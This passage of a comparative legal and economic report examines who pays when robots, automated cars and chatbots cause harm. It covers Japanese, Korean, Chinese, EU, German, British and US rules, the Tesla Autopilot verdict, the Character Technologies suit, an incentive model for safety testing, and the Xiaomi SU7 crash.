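Prosecutors can charge people inside a company if the evidence shows they knew of a danger and could have acted. In 2012, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two quality managers at Mitsubishi Motors after a wheel hub broke on one of the company's trucks and the wheel came off and hit pedestrians. According to Imai, earlier accidents had shown that the hubs might be too weak, and only the company had the full information. The managers could have started the recall process but did not.

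The same reasoning could apply to a manager who reads repeated reports that a robotaxi misses cyclists at night and leaves the fleet running. Convicting an engineer over the first such failure would be much harder. Imai would place the duty to prevent such a failure on whoever could do so most cheaply, which in the Tomei case could be the algorithm's author. But an engineer who took all the care the technology of the time allowed would not be guilty. Imai's approach is also difficult to apply in practice because a large driving system rarely has a single author.

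### Should engineers be immune if they talk?

An engineer who fears prosecution has a good reason not to explain a crash to investigators. One solution would be to protect engineers and operators from prosecution if they cooperate, since even a single honest explanation could prevent many deaths.

The e-Palette investigation shows both the problem and the limits of immunity as a solution. The committee could not interview the employee, the athlete or the guard. It gave only "various circumstances" as the reason it could not interview the employee, so fear of prosecution is a plausible but unproven explanation. Immunity would not have recovered the sensor data lost when the emergency stop cut the power. It also might not have persuaded Toyota to give precise figures for the bus's braking response, which the company said varied with conditions. Without those figures, the committee could not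 determine whether an emergency stop would have prevented the collision.

Victims can object that immunity protects the people who know most about a death, including those who may have caused it. A family may want someone to answer for the death in public, which an insurer's compensation does not provide. The Mitsubishi case strengthens this objection, because a broad immunity could have protected managers who saw the warnings and did not act.

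A narrower rule seems better. It could bar prosecutors from using what people tell safety investigators, but let them use emails, logs and other evidence. Anyone who lied or destroyed records would lose the protection. Legislators would still have to decide whether prosecutors could use an incriminating email that the police found only because of an engineer's statement.

Separating investigations from blame, as the working group of Japan's transport ministry proposed, does not by itself protect a witness. The e-Palette investigation was separate, but the police still pursued the employee.

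### Executives under South Korean law

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, punishes business owners, responsible executives and companies that cause a serious accident by breaching their safety duties (Supreme Court of Korea, 2026). If a worker dies, an executive faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The Act also covers some deaths of members of the public caused by defective products, so it could apply to a manufacturer whose robot kills a passer-by.

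The duties include providing staff and money for safety and preventing repeat accidents. Prosecutors must link the breach to the death, but they do not have to show that the executive could have stopped the machine at the moment of the accident. The law firm Hwawoo, in *중대재해형사사건에서 A공공기관을변호하여불기소처분도출*, describes defending a public body after a freight wagon killed a worker. Investigators suspected the body's chief executive of failing to plan against repeat accidents. Hwawoo argued that the body had met its duties and that no breach had caused the death, and prosecutors dropped the case.

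The death of a robotics company worker in November 2023 shows how hard the Act can be to apply. He was inspecting a robot's sensor at a produce distribution centre in Goseong, South Gyeongsang province. The robot was lifting boxes of peppers onto a pallet and apparently failed to distinguish him from a box, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023). It crushed him, and he died of head and chest injuries.

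The police investigated whether the robot was defective or badly designed, but early evidence pointed more to human error, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. It is unclear whether prosecutors later charged anyone or the case reached court.

Human error would not by itself clear the executives, because they might have failed to require workers to cut the power before approaching the robot. If the robot had to be running for the inspection, they could have required a slow test mode and a colleague at the emergency stop. Prosecutors would then have to show that such a precaution would probably have saved the man. The distribution centre's managers could also be responsible if they controlled the workplace.

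The Act may not have applied to the man's employer at all, because until 27 January 2024 it did not cover businesses with fewer than 50 regular workers. If the employer was that small, prosecutors could not have used the Act against its executives, though they could still have considered ordinary negligence and workplace safety offences. In a different case in January 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Act did not apply because the factory where the accident happened had fewer than 50 workers. Since 2024 the Act has covered businesses with as few as five workers, so a small robotics company would find it much harder to avoid today.

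## How do these rules differ from those of Europe and the United States?

The European Union's new product liability rules cover stand-alone software and give injured people better access to evidence than they have in Japan, South Korea or China. American law differs most in the size of damages, because juries can add large punitive awards. Germany and Britain treat car crashes much as Japan and South Korea do. The victim collects from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer.

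### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whose rules each EU member state must put into its own law, replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

Not every state had put the directive into law by early December. Germany's parliament passed its new statute in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The statute covers apps and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the old German act still governs products marketed up to 8 December. Austria's government had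 not put its bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has put it into law, so people injured in Austria may at first have to rely on the old statute.

Under the EU directive, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A person injured by a stand-alone program can therefore claim for a defect without proving carelessness. Japanese and Korean law does not allow such claims. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer. A seller becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company within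 a month, whereas Japan has no such rule.

The directive also settles the question that divided METI's study group. A manufacturer that controls a product's software is liable for defects that a later update introduces, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Hangzhou Internet Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion when it treated a chatbot's unpredictability as a reason to apply fault liability.

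Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile a new document from its data, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes a defect if:

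- the company fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

One such breach is leaving out event logs that the law requires. This rule is close to the narrow presumption about missing records that would help victims in Japan and South Korea.

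Another presumption covers complex cases, where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. In METI's inspection AI example, the victim could show only a two-in-three chance that a better system would have prevented the injury, which might fail in a Japanese court. Two in three should be enough in a European court if the AI itself was the defective product and the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

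The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. It would therefore have given no claim to Liang, whom a chatbot misled about a university campus, or to a restaurant owner whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster.

A chatbot that was on the market before 9 December 2026 remains under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it, which makes it a new product. Companies often put a new model behind an app without changing the app's name, so lawyers are likely to argue about which new models are substantial modifications.

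### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal. Parliament's consumer protection committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission's withdrawal of the proposal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

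Members of the European Parliament argued about AI liability rules again in October 2026. In Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and blame on the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

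The charger comparison fits injuries best, and the product liability directive will already cover those. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more to people with other losses, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system. They now depend on national fault rules and on discrimination and privacy law, much as they would in Japan.

### Cars in Germany and Britain

Germany has held vehicle keepers liable since 1909. Under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* (juris translation), the keeper pays for death, injury and property damage caused by the car's operation, unless the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. A failure of the automated driving system does not normally count as force majeure, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The victim can sue the keeper's insurer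 directly.

German keeper liability is stricter than the Japanese and Korean rule because a keeper cannot avoid liability by proving that the keeper and driver took care and someone else was at fault. It also covers property damage, such as a broken fence, which Japan's keeper liability does not. Germany normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but not those with an autonomous driving function, so the keeper of a slow driverless shuttle is liable. Japan's keeper liability does not cover its slowest delivery robots.

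The German scheme caps what the keeper owes at €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one crash involving automated driving, twice the usual limit. A victim who needs more has to prove fault or a defect.

German insurers, like Japanese ones, have trouble recovering money from manufacturers. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that these claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to data. The new directive could help, because it also allows claims by those who have taken over the victim's rights, as insurers often do. But this part of German law has had little testing. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand, and no Level 4 vehicle had an operating permit in April.

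Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable to the injured person when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2018), the insurer can then pursue anyone else who was liable, and the human driver can also claim from the insurer. The owner of a Japanese Level 3 car has no such claim on the car's compulsory insurance.

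The British rule applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as automated. The law firm CMS expects a fuller authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to be in place in the second half of 2027. Much of the scheme still awaited detailed regulations in July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The scheme's safety benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, almost the same phrase that Japan's transport ministry uses.

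### Benavides v. Tesla

American product liability is mostly state law, and juries usually decide who was responsible and how much they owe. Before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Juries can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant.

In the leading case on driver assistance, a jury ordered Tesla on 1 August 2025 to pay $243 million over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 (*Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025). George McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

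The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment, as did several business groups in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked for a reversal or, if the court upheld Tesla's liability, a limit on the punitive award of three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to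 only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

The Florida jury's division of blame would not seem strange in Japan, where the mock court held the driver 60% responsible for an invented Level 2 crash. The damages, however, would seem unusually large there. In South Korea, the Gangneung family claimed about $650,000 for a child's death and his grandmother's serious injury. The Florida jury valued a death and a serious injury at about 200 times as much, before any punitive damages. That verdict is still under appeal and is not typical of American cases, and many claims settle for undisclosed amounts. But manufacturers negotiate those settlements knowing that a jury might award a very large sum.

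Discovery also has limits. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the claimants then recovered it from the car's computer. Families in other countries could also hire an expert, but they would have less reason to pay for one if they expected a much smaller award.

### A chatbot in a Florida court

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The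 two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and other American courts can disagree. It still goes further than the Hangzhou court's ruling, which classed the whole chatbot as a service. Under the Florida judge's approach, a missing age check could be a product defect even if a harmful sentence written by the chatbot could not.

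### A pedestrian hit by a car in automated mode

Suppose a car's automated system fails to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing, and the car hits the pedestrian and breaks their leg. The pedestrian did nothing wrong, and the car is insured.

| | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | What the pedestrian must prove | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The insurer, unless it recovers from the manufacturer | That the car's operation caused the injury | Treatment, lost income, pain and suffering, up to the €10 million limit |
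| Britain | The car's insurer, if the car is on the official list | The same | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Ordinary compensation |
| United States | Varies by state; often the car's insurer or the pedestrian's own | The operator, owner or manufacturer, often through a settlement | Usually carelessness or a defect | Whatever the jury finds the injury to be worth; punitive damages for serious misconduct |
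| Japan | The compulsory insurer, then the keeper's voluntary insurer | The insurers, unless they recover from the manufacturer | That the car's operation caused the injury | Ordinary compensation |
| South Korea | As in Japan | As in Japan, with better access to crash data | As in Japan | Ordinary compensation; up to triple from a manufacturer that knew of the defect, if the injury is serious |
| China | The compulsory insurer, then the "motor vehicle party" | That party or its insurer, unless it recovers from the manufacturer | That the car caused the injury, and perhaps that its side was at fault | Ordinary compensation; punitive damages if a company knowingly sold a dangerous product and the injury is serious |

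The rules for injured pedestrians in Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea differ only in details. In all four countries, the pedestrian can claim against an insurer and does not need to understand the software. In China, a dispute over the 10% cap could reduce the payment. American pedestrians may face the most difficulty at first, since many have to prove carelessness or a defect before anyone owes them anything, but they could receive the most money.

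### A false medical answer

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot tells a user that the maximum dose of a painkiller is twice the correct figure, and the user follows it and suffers liver damage. None of these legal systems requires chatbot providers to carry insurance for such harm, so the user or the user's health insurer pays for treatment first.

| | Who pays in the end | What the user must prove | Damages |
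|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The provider, if the software was defective; otherwise the user and the health insurer | A defect and its link to the injury, with help from disclosure and presumptions | Losses from the injury, and pain and suffering where national law allows |
| United States | The provider, if a jury finds against it or it settles | Carelessness, or a defect if the court treats the app as a product | Whatever the jury finds the injury to be worth; possibly punitive damages |
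| Japan | The provider, if it was careless | Carelessness and its link to the injury | Ordinary compensation |
| South Korea | As in Japan | As in Japan | As in Japan |
| China | As in Japan | As in Japan, though courts expect more care on medical questions | As in Japan |

The European claim has a serious weakness, although it looks the easiest. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the liability rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of print in 2021, under the old directive, when it held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction.

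A chatbot provider would rely on that judgment. The user could reply that a newspaper prints the same text for everybody, whereas the chatbot composed its answer by running software. The user could add that the defect was the lack of any check on dangerous doses. The user's case seems stronger, because the directive counts AI systems as software and makes manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour. But the preamble makes no exception for AI-generated text, and the Court may take years to decide.

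Warnings could also protect a provider less in Europe than in China. The Hangzhou court gave considerable weight to the provider's notices that answers might be wrong, but under the European directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The user's own carelessness could still reduce the award in either place.

Britain is outside the EU, and its 1987 product liability statute does not clearly cover stand-alone software. A British user would probably have to prove negligence, so their legal position would be closer to a Japanese user's than to a German user's.

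### Evidence, money and permits

The rules on evidence differ more in degree than in kind. American claimants have the widest access to a company's files. European claimants get narrower disclosure, but a company that refuses it faces a presumption of defect. Japanese and Chinese courts may also draw conclusions against a party that withholds documents, but they have more discretion. South Korea has a presumption of defect without a strong duty of disclosure, which is partly why the sudden-acceleration cases have been hard to win.

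American courts award larger damages than courts in almost any other country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused in 1992 to enforce the punitive part of an American judgment, and Japan's Supreme Court did the same in 1997. South Korea and China are closer to American law on this point than Germany is, because they allow punitive damages in some product liability cases. South Korea limits the total to three times the loss.

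European law is better for the victim when several parties share the blame. Under Florida law, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*, matching its share of the blame, and Chinese courts usually start from the same principle. Under the new directive, another person's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. If the loss were €1 million and the blame were divided as in *Benavides*, the manufacturer would owe €330,000 under Florida law and the full €1 million under the directive, though it could then try to recover the driver's share. If the driver had no money, this difference could matter more to the victim than any presumption.

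Western governments also use permits, so the difference from Asia is not simply one of permits versus lawsuits. Germany approves the areas where Level 4 vehicles may run, and Britain is building its own authorisation scheme. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The US federal government, by contrast, lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of approving each model before sale.

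For chatbots, China relies more than the others on official filing and on orders to remove content or retrain a model. But the European Commission also has powers under the AI Act, and Stanciuc reported in October 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their AI agents.

### Does a liking for robots explain the law?

Culture is a popular explanation for Asian robot policy. The usual argument is that the Japanese accept robots because Shinto allows objects to have spirits and because they grew up with friendly machines such as Astro Boy, while Western audiences grew up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. A society that likes robots might be slower to blame their makers.

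The cultural explanation depends on the doubtful premise that the Japanese are unusually positive about robots. Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries for a 2007 study and found that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, while the Americans were the most positive. The participants did not represent their countries, since about half came from universities and the others from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, but the result still counts against the cultural explanation.

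Culture does not explain the rules well. Japan adopted keeper liability in 1955 and its product liability statute in 1994, and both apply to robots because they cover vehicles and products generally. The European Parliament also raised the idea of making robots "electronic persons", so the idea was not peculiar to Asia. Culture may explain why South Korea's draft Robot Ethics Charter included an instruction to respect robots as friends, but that draft had no legal force.

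A more plausible cultural argument is that Japanese people prefer harmony to litigation, so manufacturers have less to fear from lawsuits, whatever the law provides. The legal scholar John Haley disputed this in 1978, attributing Japan's low litigation rate to a shortage of judges and lawyers. Ramseyer and Nakazato presented evidence in 1989 that the families of people killed in Japanese traffic accidents usually claimed compensation and settled for about what a court would have awarded. Predictable damages and compulsory insurance could explain these settlements at least as well as a dislike of conflict.

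Legal borrowing explains much more. Until 2002, German keepers had a defence very similar to the three-part one in Japan's 1955 Act. Germany kept most of the defence's wording in section 17 of its own act, which covers claims between keepers and refers to "due diligence", defects and malfunctions. South Korea's keeper rule closely resembles Japan's.

Japan's and South Korea's product liability statutes also draw on European law. The EU's 1985 directive covered movables, including those built into other things or buildings, with a development-risk defence and a ten-year limit. Both statutes have the same defence and limit, and both define a product as a movable. The clearest difference is now the treatment of stand-alone software, and it seems to exist largely because Europe has rewritten the old definition while Japan and South Korea have not.

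Borrowing explains only part of these rules. China's Supreme People's Court made its own choice in 2026 to apply fault liability to generative AI, largely for reasons of industrial policy. METI likewise wrote its guidance for companies that were hesitating to use AI. Industrial policy has influenced Europe too. Stanciuc notes that the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. Governments everywhere that want an AI industry seem reluctant to create new liability for it, and they have mostly not changed the older, stricter rules for cars.

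Ageing populations explain the demand for autonomous machines better than they explain who pays for accidents. About 29% of Japanese people are 65 or older, compared with about 23% of Germans and 20% of South Koreans. A shortage of drivers and carers is a good reason to permit driverless buses and fund safety tests for care robots. But Japan chose keeper liability when only about 5% of its people were 65 or older, and South Korea followed in 1963 with an even younger population. An older society could also want stricter liability, because its pedestrians are frailer.

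The next reforms in Japan and South Korea will test these explanations. Japan's Consumer Commission has been hearing proposals to change the Product Liability Act, and Korean lawyers were studying the new European directive while it was still a draft. If either country adds software to its definition of a product in words close to Europe's, that would be strong evidence of borrowing. If either keeps the old definition mainly to protect its AI companies, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

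## Do the rules give companies a reason to make machines safer?

Japanese, South Korean and Chinese law gives companies some reason to make machines safer, but often less than the compensation paid to victims would suggest, because a manufacturer responds to the share it has to pay, and an insurer or a car's keeper may pay most of it. Studies of medical devices and human drivers suggest that liability changes behaviour, although none tested AI. In China, regulators and worried customers have put more visible pressure on carmakers since 2025 than lawsuits have. Liability gives a company the least reason to prevent a rare disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

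### What a company gains from being careful

Economists usually assume that a company chooses the level of care that minimizes the sum of its precaution costs and the part of the expected harm it will have to pay for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much to develop this model.

Suppose a company makes and runs a fleet of robotaxis, and each crash causes harm worth 1 million in any currency. Without extra precautions, the fleet has 10 crashes a year. Spending 2 million on testing would reduce this to 6, and spending 5 million would reduce it to 5.

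| Level of care | Cost of care (millions) | Crashes | Total cost to everyone (millions) | Company's cost if it pays 40% of the harm | Company's cost if it pays 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Middle | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The middle level is best for society, because the high level costs 3 million more and prevents only one more crash. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would also choose the middle level. But a company that pays for only 40% would do no testing, because spending 2 million on it would save only 1.6 million in damages. The company's choice changes at a 50% share, where the middle level and no testing each cost it 5 million.

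The best level of care depends on how much harm each crash causes. If each crash cost 4 million, perhaps because more of them were fatal, the totals would be 40, 26 and 25 million, and the high level would be best. Low awards therefore weaken the incentive in the same way as victims losing their cases. If a crash costs 1 million but courts award 400,000, the company pays only 40% of the harm even if every victim wins.

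### Why companies pay less than the full harm

The simplest reason a company might not make its machines safer is that victims can't always prove a defect. In the example, if victims can prove a defect in only four crashes out of 10, the company pays 40% of the losses and does no testing. If victims won two more cases out of 10, the company would pay 60% and start testing. Rules on logs and disclosure can help victims prove their cases, so they affect safety as well as fairness.

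Weak recourse has the same effect, but it is harder to notice because the victims are still fully compensated. Suppose a separate taxi company runs the robotaxis in Japan, and its insurers pay for all 10 crashes but recover the money from the manufacturer in only three. The manufacturer pays 3 million if it does no testing and 3.8 million if it chooses the middle level of testing, so it does none.

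Higher damages can make up for the cases victims don't win. If victims win only two cases in 10, a manufacturer under ordinary liability pays 2 million if it doesn't test and 3.2 million if it does. If courts tripled every award, it would pay 6 million without testing and 5.6 million with it, so testing would save money. But South Korea's treble damages apply only if the manufacturer knew of the defect, so they give it a strong reason to fix known dangers and much less reason to look for unknown ones. Tripling can also go too far. If victims won every case and always received triple damages, the middle and high levels would cost the company the same, and any larger multiple would make it overspend.

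Whether insurance encourages safety depends on how insurers set premiums. If an insurer charges 10 million whatever the company does, testing only adds to the company's costs. If the premium falls by 4 million when the fleet becomes safer, the company saves money by testing as long as the tests cost less than that. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken them when they cannot.

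Insurance premiums can also give a manufacturer a reason to make safer vehicles even if nobody sues it. If insurers charged taxi companies 4 million less for a safer model, those companies would pay up to 4 million more for it, and the manufacturer would earn back its 2 million. Vehicle-keeper liability could therefore reward safe design even where recourse fails. This works only if insurers can tell which model is safer. They can count crashes without understanding the software, but serious crashes are rare in a small fleet, and a large update can make last year's crash record a poor predictor of next year's risk.

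Pony.ai, the Chinese robotaxi company, presents lower insurance costs as a selling point for its driverless trucks. Xiao Ping, a product manager at the company, told China Securities Journal in August 2026 that insuring a conventional light delivery truck usually costs more than 15,000 yuan a year. Xiao expected customers to save over 10,000 yuan of that once driverless trucks run at scale. This company forecast compares driverless trucks with human-driven ones, and does not show whether insurance would cost less for trucks from more careful manufacturers. Sun Lei, also of Pony.ai, said the industry still had no standard insurance for Level 4, only temporary policies covering 5 million yuan per vehicle and, in some cities, mutual funds that companies pay into. If every company contributed the same amount to a fund, it would do little to reward the safest one.

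### Fault, strict liability and the number of machines

Fault liability and strict liability can lead to the same level of care but to different numbers of machines on the road. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, traces this point to a 1980 paper by Shavell. Under either rule a company has a reason to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability also makes it consider the harm those precautions don't prevent.

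Suppose the robotaxi company would earn 5 million a year before paying for precautions or crashes. Under fault liability, if courts treat the middle level as reasonable care, the company spends 2 million on precautions, owes nothing for the remaining six crashes, and makes a profit of 3 million. Under strict liability it would also owe 6 million in damages and lose 3 million, so it would keep the robotaxis off the road. If nobody outside the company benefits from the service, strict liability gives the better result, because the fleet causes more harm than it is worth. But if the robotaxis replace more dangerous human drivers, keeping them off the road could be a mistake.

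Fault liability rewards care more than strict liability does, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable. Suppose again that only 40% of claims against a careless company succeed. Under fault liability, the company expects to pay 4 million if it does no testing and only the 2 million cost of testing if it does, so it tests. Under strict liability with the same success rate, it did not. In this example, fault liability gives the company a reason to test as long as more than 20% of victims can prove carelessness.

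That advantage depends on courts being able to recognise reasonable care. If a judge looks mainly at warnings and certificates, a company will invest in those and may neglect a precaution that only its engineers understand. Carelessness is also usually harder to prove than a defect, so a smaller share of claims would probably succeed under fault liability. The default of fault liability for chatbots in China's SPC Opinions could therefore lead companies to take reasonable care if courts use their powers over evidence firmly, but very little care if they do not.

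When automated cars hit each other, strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave the risk of accidents about where it would be with no liability at all, according to the model in Shavell (2020), *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. A simple case suggests why. Suppose either of two manufacturers could have prevented a crash that costs 1 million. If they split the damages, each saves only 500,000 by preventing it, which is roughly what its own customers would have lost anyway. Shavell proposes a different form of strict liability in which manufacturers pay damages to the state, so that each could face the whole loss without any victim being compensated twice.

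The proposal is designed for roads where most cars drive themselves, and none of the three countries has such roads yet. When a car hits a pedestrian, there is no manufacturer on the pedestrian's side to share the loss, so the simpler model is still the better guide for crashes like the one in Zhuzhou.

### What studies of liability have found

The closest evidence on product safety comes from American medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines the effects of lawsuits over particular types of device. After the lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new products of those types, but the decline did not spread to other types, and they did not patent less. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices.

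Lawsuits may follow bad products that companies would have abandoned anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the lawsuits themselves had an effect. Galasso and Luo therefore also used two rule changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons largely unrelated to what companies were inventing. One concerned public information about harmful incidents, and the other when federal law overrides state law. These tests confirmed the main results.

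An earlier study is less encouraging. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits against American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The suppliers did not patent significantly fewer polymers, but innovation in implants, further down the supply chain, fell sharply.

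Both findings could apply to robots, since they too are physical products that can injure people and contain parts from many firms. A company that sells image-recognition software to thousands of customers might stop selling to a small maker of care robots if one accident could expose it to a huge claim. But the effects may differ in size, because American juries can award far more than Asian courts usually do, and a manufacturer can update a robot's software overnight, which it cannot do with an implant inside a patient. The results are even less informative about chatbots, for which companies rarely face product liability in the three countries.

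Evidence on car insurance concerns drivers more than manufacturers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, analysed data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws. Under no-fault laws, drivers claim more from their own insurers and have less right to sue each other. The study used instrumental variables, a method for isolating changes in insurance and liability that were not caused by trends in road deaths. It found that reducing liability through no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%, and that wider insurance cover also raised them. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same study, puts the no-fault effect at about 10%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact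 size.

This is probably because some insured drivers take less care or drive more. Having insurance will not make a robotaxi speed, so the 6% figure has little relevance to Level 4. It is more relevant to Level 2, where the human still has to watch the road. The study applies to manufacturers only by analogy, in that a company that rarely pays for crashes may also decide to take less care. Japan's and South Korea's rules also differ from American no-fault laws in that the keeper remains liable to the person the car injures.

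Shavell is himself sceptical that product liability does much for safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell point out that getting one dollar to a victim through the American liability system costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They also find no good evidence that product liability has made products significantly safer. Companies already lose sales when they harm customers, and often have to satisfy safety regulators. They defended the argument, especially for widely sold products, in a reply to critics the same year.

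The lack of good evidence does not prove that liability has no effect, since accidents prevented by lawsuits are hard to count. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that liability may be worth its cost where market forces and regulation are weak. Cars seem to be the clearest case where both are strong, at least for the safety of the people inside. Customers have less reason to pay for the safety of pedestrians. They also cannot easily tell how often a chatbot makes false statements about strangers, and those strangers are not its customers. On this reasoning, stricter liability might improve safety more for chatbots than for cars, which is nearly the opposite of how the three countries have set their rules.

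Good public data linking claims or awards to later accident rates is hard to find for Japan, South Korea and China. China's recalls are better documented. Li and Park report in *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* that Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles in August 2026, because people might be unable to open the doors in an emergency. The remedies were mostly warning labels and software updates, which an industry analyst expected to cost little. Cheap remedies make companies more willing to recall cars, but they also make a recall a weak punishment for a bad design. The recall figures show that regulators are paying attention, but they don't show that liability is making cars safer.

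### What changed after the Xiaomi crash

The crash of a Xiaomi SU7 on 29 March 2025 is the best documented recent case of a driver-assistance accident followed by changes in the industry. The electric car was travelling at 116 km/h at night on an expressway in Anhui province with its Level 2 motorway function on. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane. According to Xiaomi's account in Shen, *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, the car detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow down. The driver took over and kept braking, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. Three university students died.

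Investors and customers reacted first. Xiaomi's shares fell 5.5% on 1 April, according to Xu's *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details* (2025). Orders for the SU7 fell 57%, from 83,400 in March to 35,600 in April, according to Citi research cited in Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025).

The crash was only one reason orders dropped. More than 300 buyers of a sports version also wanted to cancel because they thought Xiaomi had misled them about its bonnet, and Deutsche Bank named that dispute as one of several causes. Retail sales fell much less than orders, from 29,200 in March to 27,200 in April.

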